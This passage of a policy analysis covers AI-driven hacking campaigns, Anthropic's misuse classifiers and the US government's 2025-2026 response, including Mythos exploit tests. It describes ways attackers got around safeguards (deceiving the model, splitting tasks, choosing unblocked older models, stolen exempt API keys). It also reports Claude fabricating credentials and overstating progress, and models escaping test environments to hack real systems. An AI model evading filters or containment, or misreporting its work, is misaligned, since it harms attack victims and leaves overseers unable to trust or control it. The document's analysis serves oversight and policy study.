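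In March 2025, before the attacks, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and this agreement is the closest thing the industry has to a shared channel. Anthropic also passes threat indicators to chosen partners under separate agreements. These arrangements could help with attackers who use several companies' models at once, as the group that breached the Mexican government did with Claude Code and GPT-4.1. But outsiders cannot tell how often the companies warn each other, or whether a user banned by one can move to another.

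Anthropic has made more visible progress on a common vocabulary. Guru and colleagues contributed some of their results to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, and were discussing with MITRE how its catalogue of attack methods might cover an AI that runs an attack by itself. Companies will find it hard to compare such cases until they agree on names for them.

### The argument for releasing capable models

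Anthropic argued in its November 2025 report that it should keep releasing models that people could misuse on this scale because defenders need the same abilities. Its investigators had used Claude extensively to analyze the enormous amount of data from the espionage campaign, and the company urged security teams to try AI for detecting threats, finding weaknesses and responding to attacks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued more broadly that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

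One objection is that attackers can put a new model to use faster than defenders can. An attacker needs to find only one way in and can tolerate the model's mistakes, while a defender has to test a fix before installing it and may have hundreds of systems to fix. Many of the victims in 2025 and 2026, such as hospitals and political parties, probably lacked the staff to improve their security with a better model, so access to one would not have helped them much.

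The argument also supports a weaker conclusion than the one Anthropic drew from it. If defenders need a model, a developer can give it to them first. Anthropic moved toward this in 2026 with Glasswing and its verification scheme, which suggests it had partly accepted the objection.

Holding back a model that is months ahead of anything else attackers could get could give defenders time to fix flaws that attackers cannot yet find. Holding back a model achieves little when equally capable ones are free to download, since attackers can use another company's model, as they did against Taiwan's government.

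### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, those among the most capable. The company had found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause was to last until the classifiers improved.

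Some coverage confused the release pause with other decisions Amodei announced in the same essay. Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. It had also postponed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Johnson reported the six weeks as part of the release pause.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that no security incident, or credible concern about one, caused the delay to pretraining. Anthropic wanted that time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Because the statement was about pretraining, it neither confirms nor rules out that past attacks influenced the release pause.

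No public evidence directly ties the release pause to the 2025 attacks. Amodei's stated reason was that more capable models need better filters. Johnson discussed the announcement in the context of a summer when models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies had escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked real systems. Filters against misuse would not obviously have prevented those escapes, because nobody had asked the models to break out.

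An indirect link between the attacks and the pause is plausible. Anthropic had expanded its cyber classifiers because of the espionage campaign, and what it learned from catching attackers presumably helped it judge that its current filters were too weak. But the filters also cover biological misuse, and Amodei did not single out hacking when he explained the pause.

Anthropic backed its stated concern by reassigning staff. Amodei said the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, and was moving more than 100 others (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent after it announced the delays.

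Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction but thought that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. That criticism is about controlling superintelligent AI, so even if Lifland is right, a pause until the filters improve could be a reasonable response to hacking by today's criminals.

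### Do the safeguards work?

The most favourable evidence for the safeguards is that none of the hacking cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved Fable or Mythos models. The safeguards may be the reason, but attackers may also have found cheaper models sufficient, and Anthropic may have failed to detect some attackers. Anthropic did find one case in which the stronger models were misused for illicit distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a rival model.

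The cases involving Anthropic's weaker models continued for about four months after real-time blocking began, but the attackers did not necessarily get past the blocks. Before October 2026, the verification scheme for lifting blocks covered only Sonnet 5 and Opus models from 4.7 onward, which suggests that older models and Haiku had no blocks. If so, an attacker could avoid them by choosing an older model.

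Independent tests would be more convincing. Anthropic has given American and British government testers versions of its models with and without safeguards, along with access to its classifiers' scores. OpenAI gave the same testers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to evaluate its abilities and safeguards, but its announcement included no results. The refusals that defenders complain about show only that the filters are active. For now, the best evidence of the filters' quality is Anthropic's admission in November that they were not good enough for its next models.

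Attackers can get around some of these measures with stolen access keys. The hacktivist in the 2026 cases ran a campaign for a month on other customers' API keys, and criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack more organisations, including a French retail chain. An identity check does not stop someone using a verified customer's key, and a ban falls on the customer. A filter that reads each request should still work, unless the key belongs to a security team that is exempt from the filter, because the exemption then covers the thief too.

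Anthropic seems to have recognised this. It requires members of the verification programme to replace their keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the programme's lowest tier will no longer accept long-lived keys. A seven-day limit would have cut off both thieves within a week unless they could steal a new key. But the rule applies only to organisations in the programme, and thieves can take keys from any customer.

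None of these measures applies to a model running on an attacker's own computers. Open-source models were enough for the attackers who broke into Taiwan's government. Anthropic's filters may also have little text to check when someone pairs Claude Code with another company's model, as in the campaign that Hunt.io uncovered in June 2026.

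## What did governments do before April 2026?

Between the extortion report of August 2025 and the announcement of Mythos in April 2026, most of the visible official response came from the US Congress, as statements, letters and one hearing. Members of both parties took the espionage report seriously within weeks. But nobody brought a bill to the hearing, and Anthropic was still asking Congress for much the same things afterwards.

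### Little reaction to the extortion case

Officials had good reason to care about the extortion case. Bloomberg's *Anthropic says attacker used AI tool in widespread hacks* (2025) reported that the victims included government and emergency services. Many of the people affected were probably American, since the stolen data included Social Security numbers. Anthropic gave technical indicators to the authorities, who may have acted on them privately, but legislators showed little sign of having noticed the case.

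In December 2025, Senators Hassan, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Anthropic to find out how AI companies stopped scammers from using their products (Hassan and Hawley, 2025). They asked 16 questions, including how Anthropic checked users' identities, how it kept banned users from coming back, and whether it looked for links to criminal networks. As evidence that people could misuse AI models, they cited Fox News and *Scientific American*, but not Anthropic's own report on the extortion case. They may have left it out because they were writing about scams rather than extortion, but most of their questions applied equally well to both.

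Nobody mentioned the extortion case at that month's congressional hearing on AI and cybersecurity either. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, called the espionage campaign the first known AI-powered attack on the United States, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's transcript. But the extortionist had almost certainly hit American organisations months earlier.

### The first three weeks after the espionage report

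On the day the espionage report came out, Senator Chris Murphy wrote that AI was "going to destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority "tomorrow". Yann LeCun dismissed the post as the product of manipulation. Common Dreams quoted both Murphy and Scott Wiener, a California state senator who had worked for two years on legislation to make large AI developers test for catastrophic risks or at least disclose their safety practices. Wiener complained that the industry, though not Anthropic, still wanted a federal ban on state AI rules with nothing to replace them.

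Republicans on the House Committee on Homeland Security concentrated on defence. Its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said on Bloomberg television the following week that defenders needed AI because people could not fight such attacks alone. On 26 November, Garbarino and two subcommittee chairmen invited the heads of Anthropic, Google Cloud and Quantum XChange to testify. Quantum XChange sells protection against quantum computers, which may one day break today's encryption. Garbarino told Axios that a foreign adversary had used a commercial AI system for "nearly an entire cyber operation with minimal human involvement" (*Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack*).

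The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) was more careful in its letter to Anthropic, noting that people had stepped in at strategic decisions and that Claude had overstated its progress and fabricated credentials. The chairmen thought the case mattered because a capable state had done this much with a commercial American product even though the provider had strong safeguards and responded quickly.

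They also connected the case to quantum computing, which widened the scope of the hearing before it began. They wrote that spies who used AI to steal encrypted data now might decrypt it later with a quantum computer. Security specialists share this concern, but Anthropic had not reported that the group was stealing data for this purpose.

The House Committee on Homeland Security's press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), pointed to two cybersecurity bills that the House had passed in November. One would renew grants to state and local governments, and the other would set up a task force on hackers backed by the Chinese state. Neither was a response to Anthropic. The committee had approved the grants bill in September and the task force bill in April, and the House had unanimously passed a version of the task force bill in the previous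 Congress.

On 2 December, Hassan and Ernst (2025), again a Democrat and a Republican, sent six questions to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president and coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. They asked:

- when Anthropic had told the government about the attack
- which agencies were investigating and how they were helping the victims
- whether the group had targeted American agencies or contractors
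- whether Cairncross's office knew of similar cases
- how it would work with AI companies to limit such attacks
- what Congress could do to help

These were useful questions, because Anthropic had said little in its reports about what the government did. The senators were less careful with the numbers, writing that Claude had executed 80 to 90 per cent of the operation "without any human involvement". In its full report, Anthropic had applied that figure only to tactical work.

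The senators wanted answers by 9 January 2026. Cairncross's office did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Cybersecurity Dive, which wrote that it was unclear how cybersecurity fitted into the White House's AI strategy. The administration's AI Action Plan contained little on the subject, but it directed agencies to help critical infrastructure operators track and counter AI-related threats.

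### The hearing of 17 December

Anthropic sent Logan Graham to the hearing instead of its chief executive. The other witnesses were Royal Hansen of Google, Eddy Zervigon of Quantum XChange and Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who used to run security at Twitter. The hearing lasted about two and a half hours, including a break for votes.

Members generally agreed that the case was serious, but they drew different lessons from it.

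| Member | What the case showed | What the member wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Ogles, Republican, Tennessee | China was deliberately trying to undermine the United States and the West | More sharing of information among companies, government and allies |
| Josh Brecheen, Republican, Oklahoma | Such attacks work, and attackers will find other AI if American companies guard theirs | Better protection of federal networks and faster warnings |
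| Bennie Thompson, Democrat, Mississippi | New technology can change cybersecurity very quickly | Scrutiny of staff cuts at federal agencies and a long renewal of the law on sharing threat information |
| Seth Magaziner, Democrat, Rhode Island | China was already using AI against the United States | A halt to sales of advanced chips to China, and minimum standards for AI products |
| Morgan Luttrell, Republican, Texas | People had helped to catch an attack of a kind that might soon need no people | Quicker detection, though Luttrell doubted that Congress could regulate AI fast enough |

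Several speakers described the campaign as an attack on the United States, and Ogles went furthest, calling it an intentional attack to undermine the country. But Graham wrote in a statement that the targets were foreign governments and global companies. Some of those companies may well have been American, but Anthropic has not named them. The speakers' description made the case more urgent for Congress, but it went beyond the published evidence.

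Eight members asked questions, and only Magaziner and Luttrell pressed Graham on how the attack or its detection had worked. Magaziner asked why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to notice the attack. Graham answered that the group had hidden its location, deceived the model and split its work into pieces that each looked harmless. Magaziner thought that requests to find weaknesses in one's own systems should be flagged immediately. That would also flag many honest security workers, as Anthropic found when it began blocking such work by default in 2026.

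Luttrell asked whether the attackers might still be hiding inside Claude, watching Anthropic repair it. Graham explained that the attackers had used Claude as customers and had not broken into Anthropic. Luttrell's question suggests that a listener could easily miss this distinction.

China came up throughout the hearing, often in connection with President Trump's recent decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there. Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, spent most of his first turn on chips and on the industry's need for skilled immigrants. Magaziner asked whether anyone in the room would defend the chip sales, and nobody did.

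Quantum computing took up nearly all of Zervigon's testimony and a good part of the closing discussion. Members also asked about training workers, the environmental cost of data centres and the Texas electricity grid. LaMonica McIver, a New Jersey Democrat, did not ask about the espionage campaign.

Federal staffing came up mainly in written statements. Thompson wrote that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main civilian agency for defending American networks, had lost hundreds of employees in 2025. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, wrote that the administration had pushed out AI experts, engineers and data scientists. None of the witnesses came from the government, so none could answer for these decisions.

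That absence also meant members finished the hearing without learning what the government had done about the espionage attack. Dale Strong, an Alabama Republican, asked how much the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency could see when people misused AI tools, and Graham did not know. Brecheen wanted to thank whichever part of the department had worked with Anthropic, but Graham could not name one and offered to follow up. Thompson hoped to question the agency's officials soon.

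LaCasse reported in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* that nobody at the hearing proposed specific legislation. Ogles called the campaign a wake-up call and imagined people later asking, "Did we heed the warning?" He suggested a bipartisan working group that would report back to Congress, and told the witnesses he would answer their calls at any hour.

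Congress had heard general warnings before Anthropic's report. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* pointed out after the hearing that experts had predicted for years that AI agents would let even unsophisticated states and criminals run autonomous attacks. The report gave members a specific incident to discuss, but people had already been arguing for most of the remedies they proposed.

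### What became of Graham's three requests

Graham called at the hearing for three immediate steps: rapid government testing of AI models, stronger sharing of threat intelligence, and more help for defenders. These steps are reasonable for the next few months, but they are Anthropic's own priorities, and another witness would have listed different ones.

Under a voluntary agreement, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, was already testing Claude models before their release. Graham wanted Congress to put the center's role into law and expand it. Testing before release helps officials see dangerous abilities before attackers can use them, but a developer can decline to take part if the agreement is voluntary.

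After the hearing, Graham again urged Congress to authorise the centre permanently. He did so in a written reply to a question from Walkinshaw, which the House Committee on Homeland Security published in the hearing transcript. The reply is undated, but another witness's reply refers to a letter from the committee dated 12 February 2026, so Graham probably wrote his around then or later. The White House did not create a framework for reviewing frontier models before release until June 2026, and the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) described that framework as voluntary too.

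Anthropic had agreements to share threat information with other AI developers. Graham wanted stronger channels for sharing it between developers and the government, like those that already serve critical infrastructure. Hansen argued for using the existing centres where companies in the same industry warn each other, because AI-driven attacks will look different in healthcare than in energy.

Troy Carter, a Louisiana Democrat, asked Graham whether he was comfortable with how fast information was moving. "It should always happen faster and more," Graham said. In his later written reply, Graham again asked Congress to set up formal channels, which suggests it had not yet done so.

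Meanwhile, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was about to expire. The Act gives companies privacy and liability protection when they share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Without that protection, lawyers might advise a company to keep quiet after an attack. Thanedar warned that the Act would lapse on 30 January 2026 and called for a ten-year extension. Coates called renewal critical, and Hansen said that Google strongly supported it.

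The deadline is a poor measure of the espionage report's influence. The law predated both of Anthropic's reports by a decade, and companies and members of Congress had their own reasons to want it renewed. Renewing it meant keeping an existing protection, not creating the channels between AI developers and the government that Graham was asking for.

**Tools for defenders.** Graham addressed this request mainly to industry. Anthropic had already supplied its models to many of the largest cybersecurity companies and released a tool that checks code for flaws. Google already had Big Sleep, which finds unknown flaws, and CodeMender, which fixes them. All of this came before the hearing, so the hearing did not prompt it.

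Graham thought the government should decide which infrastructure most needed protection and remove barriers to using AI to defend it. Coates gave figures that show why finding flaws is only part of the problem. A 2025 Verizon report found that organisations fully fixed only about 54 per cent of the flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and took a median of 32 days to do so. Attackers could begin mass exploitation of flaws on the government's list of known dangers in a median of five days.

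The government seems to have left its part largely undone as of early April. In May 2026, House members wrote to Cairncross asking him to work out a plan with industry for handling large numbers of AI-discovered flaws (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). They also asked for trusted defenders to get wider access to the AI tools that find such flaws.

In his written reply, Graham presented three recommendations from his testimony, but he replaced tools for defenders with controls on exports of advanced chips. He called these controls "the single most important structural safeguard we have". Walkinshaw had asked how AI safety could keep up with quantum computing, so the change may simply reflect the question, but it also shows how central chips had become to Anthropic's argument.

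### Decisions that pulled the other way

Anthropic was arguing against chip sales to China before the hearing. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), the company's head of national security, urged senators on 2 December to oppose exports of H200-class chips. Chhabra also praised the administration for withholding the more powerful Blackwell chips. By 17 December, Trump had agreed to the H200 sales.

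At the hearing, Graham connected the espionage case to this dispute. He argued that the spies had to use an American model because chip controls had held back China's AI, and that this allowed Anthropic to catch them. He added that if Chinese developers had enough chips to match American models, attackers could use Chinese models instead, where no American company could see them.

The argument is plausible, but the case supports only part of it. Anthropic caught the spies because they used Claude, but they may have had alternatives, since people choose a model for convenience as well as ability. By the middle of 2026 attackers were also using DeepSeek's models in real intrusions, even though China had fewer advanced chips. Stricter chip controls might delay stronger Chinese models, but people could keep using the ones they had already downloaded.

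The reported Chinese campaign using American AI did not stop the administration from approving the sales, which Anthropic and several Democrats considered dangerous. There is no reason to think that the administration approved them because of the espionage case, or that it considered the case and dismissed it. Thanedar accused Trump of wanting to please a donor, saying that Nvidia's chief executive had attended a $1 million-a-plate dinner at Mar-a-Lago and donated to the White House ballroom.

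Trump also signed an order in December against state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome. Wiener had warned in November about removing state rules without a federal substitute. When McIver raised the order at the hearing, Coates said a patchwork of state rules could slow companies down, but also said the country needed clear rules and transparency. Anthropic wanted developers to disclose how they assess and reduce national security risks. State laws can require this disclosure, so limiting them before Congress had passed a federal law risked letting each company decide whether to disclose.

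Other decisions affected defences more directly. The Federal Communications Commission dropped security rules introduced for telephone companies after Chinese hacking of American networks, calling the rules "unlawful and ineffective", the Daily Herald reported. It relied instead on individual companies agreeing to improve their security. A senior official told the newspaper that American defences had not weakened, that cuts at the cybersecurity agency were justified because it had strayed from its mission, and that some of the White House's progress had to remain classified.

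The last point is hard to assess because intelligence agencies could have secretly warned victims or disrupted the hackers. A thin public record therefore does not prove that the government did little. But secret work cannot replace public rules for AI developers, or reach the thousands of hospitals, schools and small companies that need to defend themselves. In the week of the hearing, CyberScoop reported existing concerns that offensive uses of AI were developing faster than legal and policy responses.

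### Responses outside the United States

China's known response was its November denial of involvement. The denial doesn't show whether Chinese officials changed how they protect their own networks from AI-driven attacks.

Britain, the European Union and Australia also had reason to be interested, since the targets included government agencies in several countries. The public record in Washington contains little about what they did. Graham told the hearing that Anthropic worked with democratic allies on national security, and that joint testing of models had been among the most helpful kinds of cooperation. He did not connect that testing to the espionage case. Ogles, who had travelled in Central and South America and Eastern Europe to discuss cybersecurity, said that many countries there were "wholly unprepared".

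### A letter about the next model

On 2 April 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to Amodei after a release of Claude Code accidentally included some of its source code. Gottheimer asked why Anthropic had rolled back some of its internal safety protocols, and urged it to stop Chinese companies such as DeepSeek from training their models on Claude's answers. He still cited the espionage case, but mostly to explain his worry about these other issues.

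Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) reported that Gottheimer pointed to the Chinese group's use of Claude and feared that attackers would use Mythos, which Anthropic had not yet announced, for more cyberattacks. He also disagreed with the Trump administration's decision to blacklist Anthropic. The administration's dispute with Anthropic may have made officials less willing to take up the company's requests, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

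## Was it the attacks or a more capable model that moved governments in 2026?

The US government did much more about AI-driven hacking in the summer of 2026 than it had in the months since the extortion report of August 2025. The main cause was probably Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and judged too good at hacking to release to everyone. Anthropic had not reported any attack that used it. The 2025 attacks may have made officials more willing to believe the company, but the White House mentioned neither attack in its executive order of 2 June, the accompanying fact sheet, or the memorandum Trump signed later that week.

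### What Mythos could do

A zero-day attack requires finding a flaw in a program and writing an exploit, which is working code that uses the flaw to crash the program or take control of it. Earlier Claude models were good at finding flaws but very poor at writing exploits by themselves. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos could do both and combine the results into complete attacks, and that this was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting it.

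*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests. In one, Anthropic asked models to exploit flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6, its best public model at the time, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working exploits. Mozilla had already fixed these flaws, and the test left out the sandbox, a barrier that normally contains a hijacked web page. The result therefore shows skill at writing exploits, but not that Mythos could take over an up-to-date browser.

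The researchers then had Mythos look for zero-days, flaws that nobody knew about and that it therefore could not have memorised. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, started Claude Code with Mythos, and asked it in a short paragraph to find a security flaw. Mythos read the code, identified possible flaws and ran the program to test them. Separate copies worked on different files, starting with those Claude had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

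Most of the flaws were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data where it shouldn't. Standard tools can confirm such errors automatically. Automatic confirmation avoids much of the trouble the spies had in 2025, when Claude claimed to have credentials that did not work and people had to check everything.

Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs that produced it cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. One of the exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine took less than a day and less than $2,000 to build. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos for exploits in the evening and had working ones by morning. But Mythos could not exploit a flaw it had found in software that keeps cloud customers'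 systems separate, and the best-known flaw it found in FFmpeg, a video program, was not critical.

A broader test covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Mythos took full control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 took over none. That is a low rate, but an attacker may need only one target if the program is widely used.

Anthropic at first had less evidence for its claim to have found thousands of serious flaws. Human reviewers had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of them. Anthropic sent reviewers the most severe-looking flaws first, so those 198 may not represent the rest. More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched, so the company could not safely describe them. It published digital fingerprints of some of its documents so it could later prove it had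 held them in April. By June its partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

### What the British government's testers found

The best independent evidence came from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. Testers gave the model puzzles in which it had to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos solved 73 per cent of the expert-level puzzles. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

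AISI had also built a simulated company network. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, though its average of 22 steps was only modestly higher than the 16 for Opus 4.6.

Of all these tests, the simulated network most resembles the 2025 campaigns, in which Claude moved from machine to machine collecting passwords. But nobody was defending the network, and Mythos was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended organisation. Mythos also failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, though it got stuck on the ordinary computers before reaching the equipment.

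In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to show that the rise from three to six on the first simulation was more than luck. The second result is more striking because no model had completed that simulation before.

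### The restricted release and the first reactions

Anthropic gave Mythos to organisations that could use it to fix important software before attackers had a similar model. *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Its head start was likely to be short, since Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for a small set of companies.

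In Britain, AISI used its results to urge organisations to install security updates, control access and keep good logs, and referred them to the National Cyber Security Centre for advice. In Washington, *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) described Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's role in AI policy after Mythos as "outsized". Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross all saw Mythos as a national security emergency, according to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026).

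Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to the model from about 50 companies to 120, for security reasons. The two sides had apparently settled this by 2 June, when Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations after weeks of collaboration with the government and others.

Some officials briefly considered much stronger measures. In remarks quoted by the advocacy group Encode, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said companies might have to show that future AIs that could create vulnerabilities were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Wiles reportedly played down his comments inside the administration.

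Trump was due to sign a milder, voluntary order on 21 May, but called off the signing a few hours before. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had each spoken to him since the previous evening, Görgen wrote, citing *The Washington Post*. The three were outside the negotiations, but they could still stop an order backed by several senior officials whom Mythos had alarmed. Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in 2025 and had since left his White House post, worried that voluntary reviews would become mandatory.

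### What the executive order required

On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Most of it consists of instructions to federal agencies. The Department of Homeland Security had 30 days to issue directives strengthening civilian agencies' defences. It also had to help state and local governments, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get AI security tools.

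Within the same period, the Treasury, working with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had to create a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. AI developers and infrastructure operators can take part voluntarily.

A separate section on new models gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask for such a decision, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The draft that Trump rejected had allowed up to 90 days. The 30-day period ends when those partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. Just Security warned that a developer and the government could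 agree to limit a model to that group indefinitely.

Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. These prosecutions would rely on existing criminal laws.

The order binds federal agencies but requires nothing of AI developers. It expressly rules out using its section on new models to create a mandatory licence. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration felt it had to show some action on AI and cybersecurity but still had little desire to regulate.

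Agencies have carried out at least the two main parts. The government launched the clearinghouse in mid-July, about two weeks late, so that AI developers and providers of essential services could share information about flaws (Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026)). Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in early August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies (Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026)). Those breaches may have added urgency, but they do not explain why the framework exists, because Trump had set the deadline in June.

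The framework was still not public in the autumn. On 13 October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters for AISI, which produced the best public evidence about Mythos. CISA's position was also uncertain. The order had given it several important jobs, but Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that it was absent from the White House's new AI task force in October.

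### The memorandum of 5 June

Commentators often group the order with a memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) treats both as signs of a more cautious approach. That description fits the order better than the memorandum, whose main purpose is to get AI into the military and intelligence agencies faster.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) binds those agencies and affects companies mainly through their contracts. Agencies must ensure that no supplier can switch off, weaken or secretly change an AI system the agencies depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant temporary exceptions. These clauses seem to have more to do with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which it had designated a "supply chain risk", than with hackers.

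The memorandum does cover some cyber risks. It tells agencies to offer AI developers help against theft, including shared threat intelligence, and to write basic security standards for the government's own national security AI. These tasks were due in early October, but some of the results may never become public because Trump also called for a classified annex. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described it as a directive to speed up adoption while protecting the technology from foreign theft and manipulation. That focus makes the memorandum weak evidence that either Mythos or the 2025 attacks changed policy.

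### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

The strictest measure came a week later, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the version with extra safeguards that Anthropic sold to the public. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls*.

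This measure did bind a developer. The department relied on a 2018 law about exports of emerging technology and on rules to keep goods from foreign military intelligence. It had never used that part of the law against a commercially available AI model, according to the security site HEAL Security. The executive order's promise not to require licences did not prevent the measure because it did not address export controls, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out.

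Anthropic said officials were worried that users could get around the safeguards limiting Fable 5's help with tasks such as finding software flaws, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5.

The government then asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June the company released the model to only a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a programme is voluntary only in name when the government punishes companies that don't comply. The centre often criticises Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the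 right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, came to much the same conclusion. Although the order's text makes compliance voluntary, a developer that has just watched the Commerce Department force a competitor's best product offline may not feel free to refuse.

### Did the model cause the response by itself?

Reporters who covered the change in Washington mostly credited Mythos. Platformer named the model as what had changed since Trump revoked President Biden's testing requirements in January 2025. The Center for American Progress wrote that Mythos had triggered the June order. Görgen's account of the argument inside the White House centres on Mythos and does not mention the 2025 attacks.

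Senior officials took Anthropic's warning about Mythos seriously even though the administration was fighting the company over military contracts and had spent a year opposing AI regulation. This suggests that they had better evidence than the company's word. Anthropic had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with them, and they could also read AISI's results.

Bessent's faction and the order's opponents were both responding to what models could do or soon would do, but they disagreed about the remedy. Sacks, who opposed the order, argued that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, so the government should strengthen American systems and leave American developers alone.

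The timing of other attacks also favours this explanation. The White House was considering government access to models before release within about a month of the Mythos announcement. There is no public sign that the Mexican and FortiGate breaches of early 2026 had led it to consider this.

The model only partly explains the response. The voluntary scheme, the clearinghouse under the Treasury and the 30-day limit came from the administration's existing policies and from arguments among the people Trump listened to, and the test results didn't require any of them.

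### Had the 2025 attacks prepared officials to believe it?

This explanation is plausible, because people more readily believe that AI can hack after attackers have used it to do so. Representative Josh Gottheimer had connected the Chinese campaign with Mythos in an early April letter, but he is a Democrat in Congress, and there is no sign that he influenced the order.

Cairncross is a more promising link between the attacks and the government's response. Two senators had sent him questions about the espionage case in December, and by May he was among the officials most alarmed by Mythos. But Bessent was equally alarmed, and the letters and hearing that followed the espionage report did not involve his department, the Treasury. If both men reacted the same way, the earlier attacks may not have made much difference.

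The language of the response is ambiguous. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) described the risk as models that can find unknown flaws, write exploits and "carry out complex cyber operations with minimal human input". The first two abilities sound like those of Mythos. The third resembles how members of Congress had described the espionage campaign, but it would also fit AISI's test on a simulated network.

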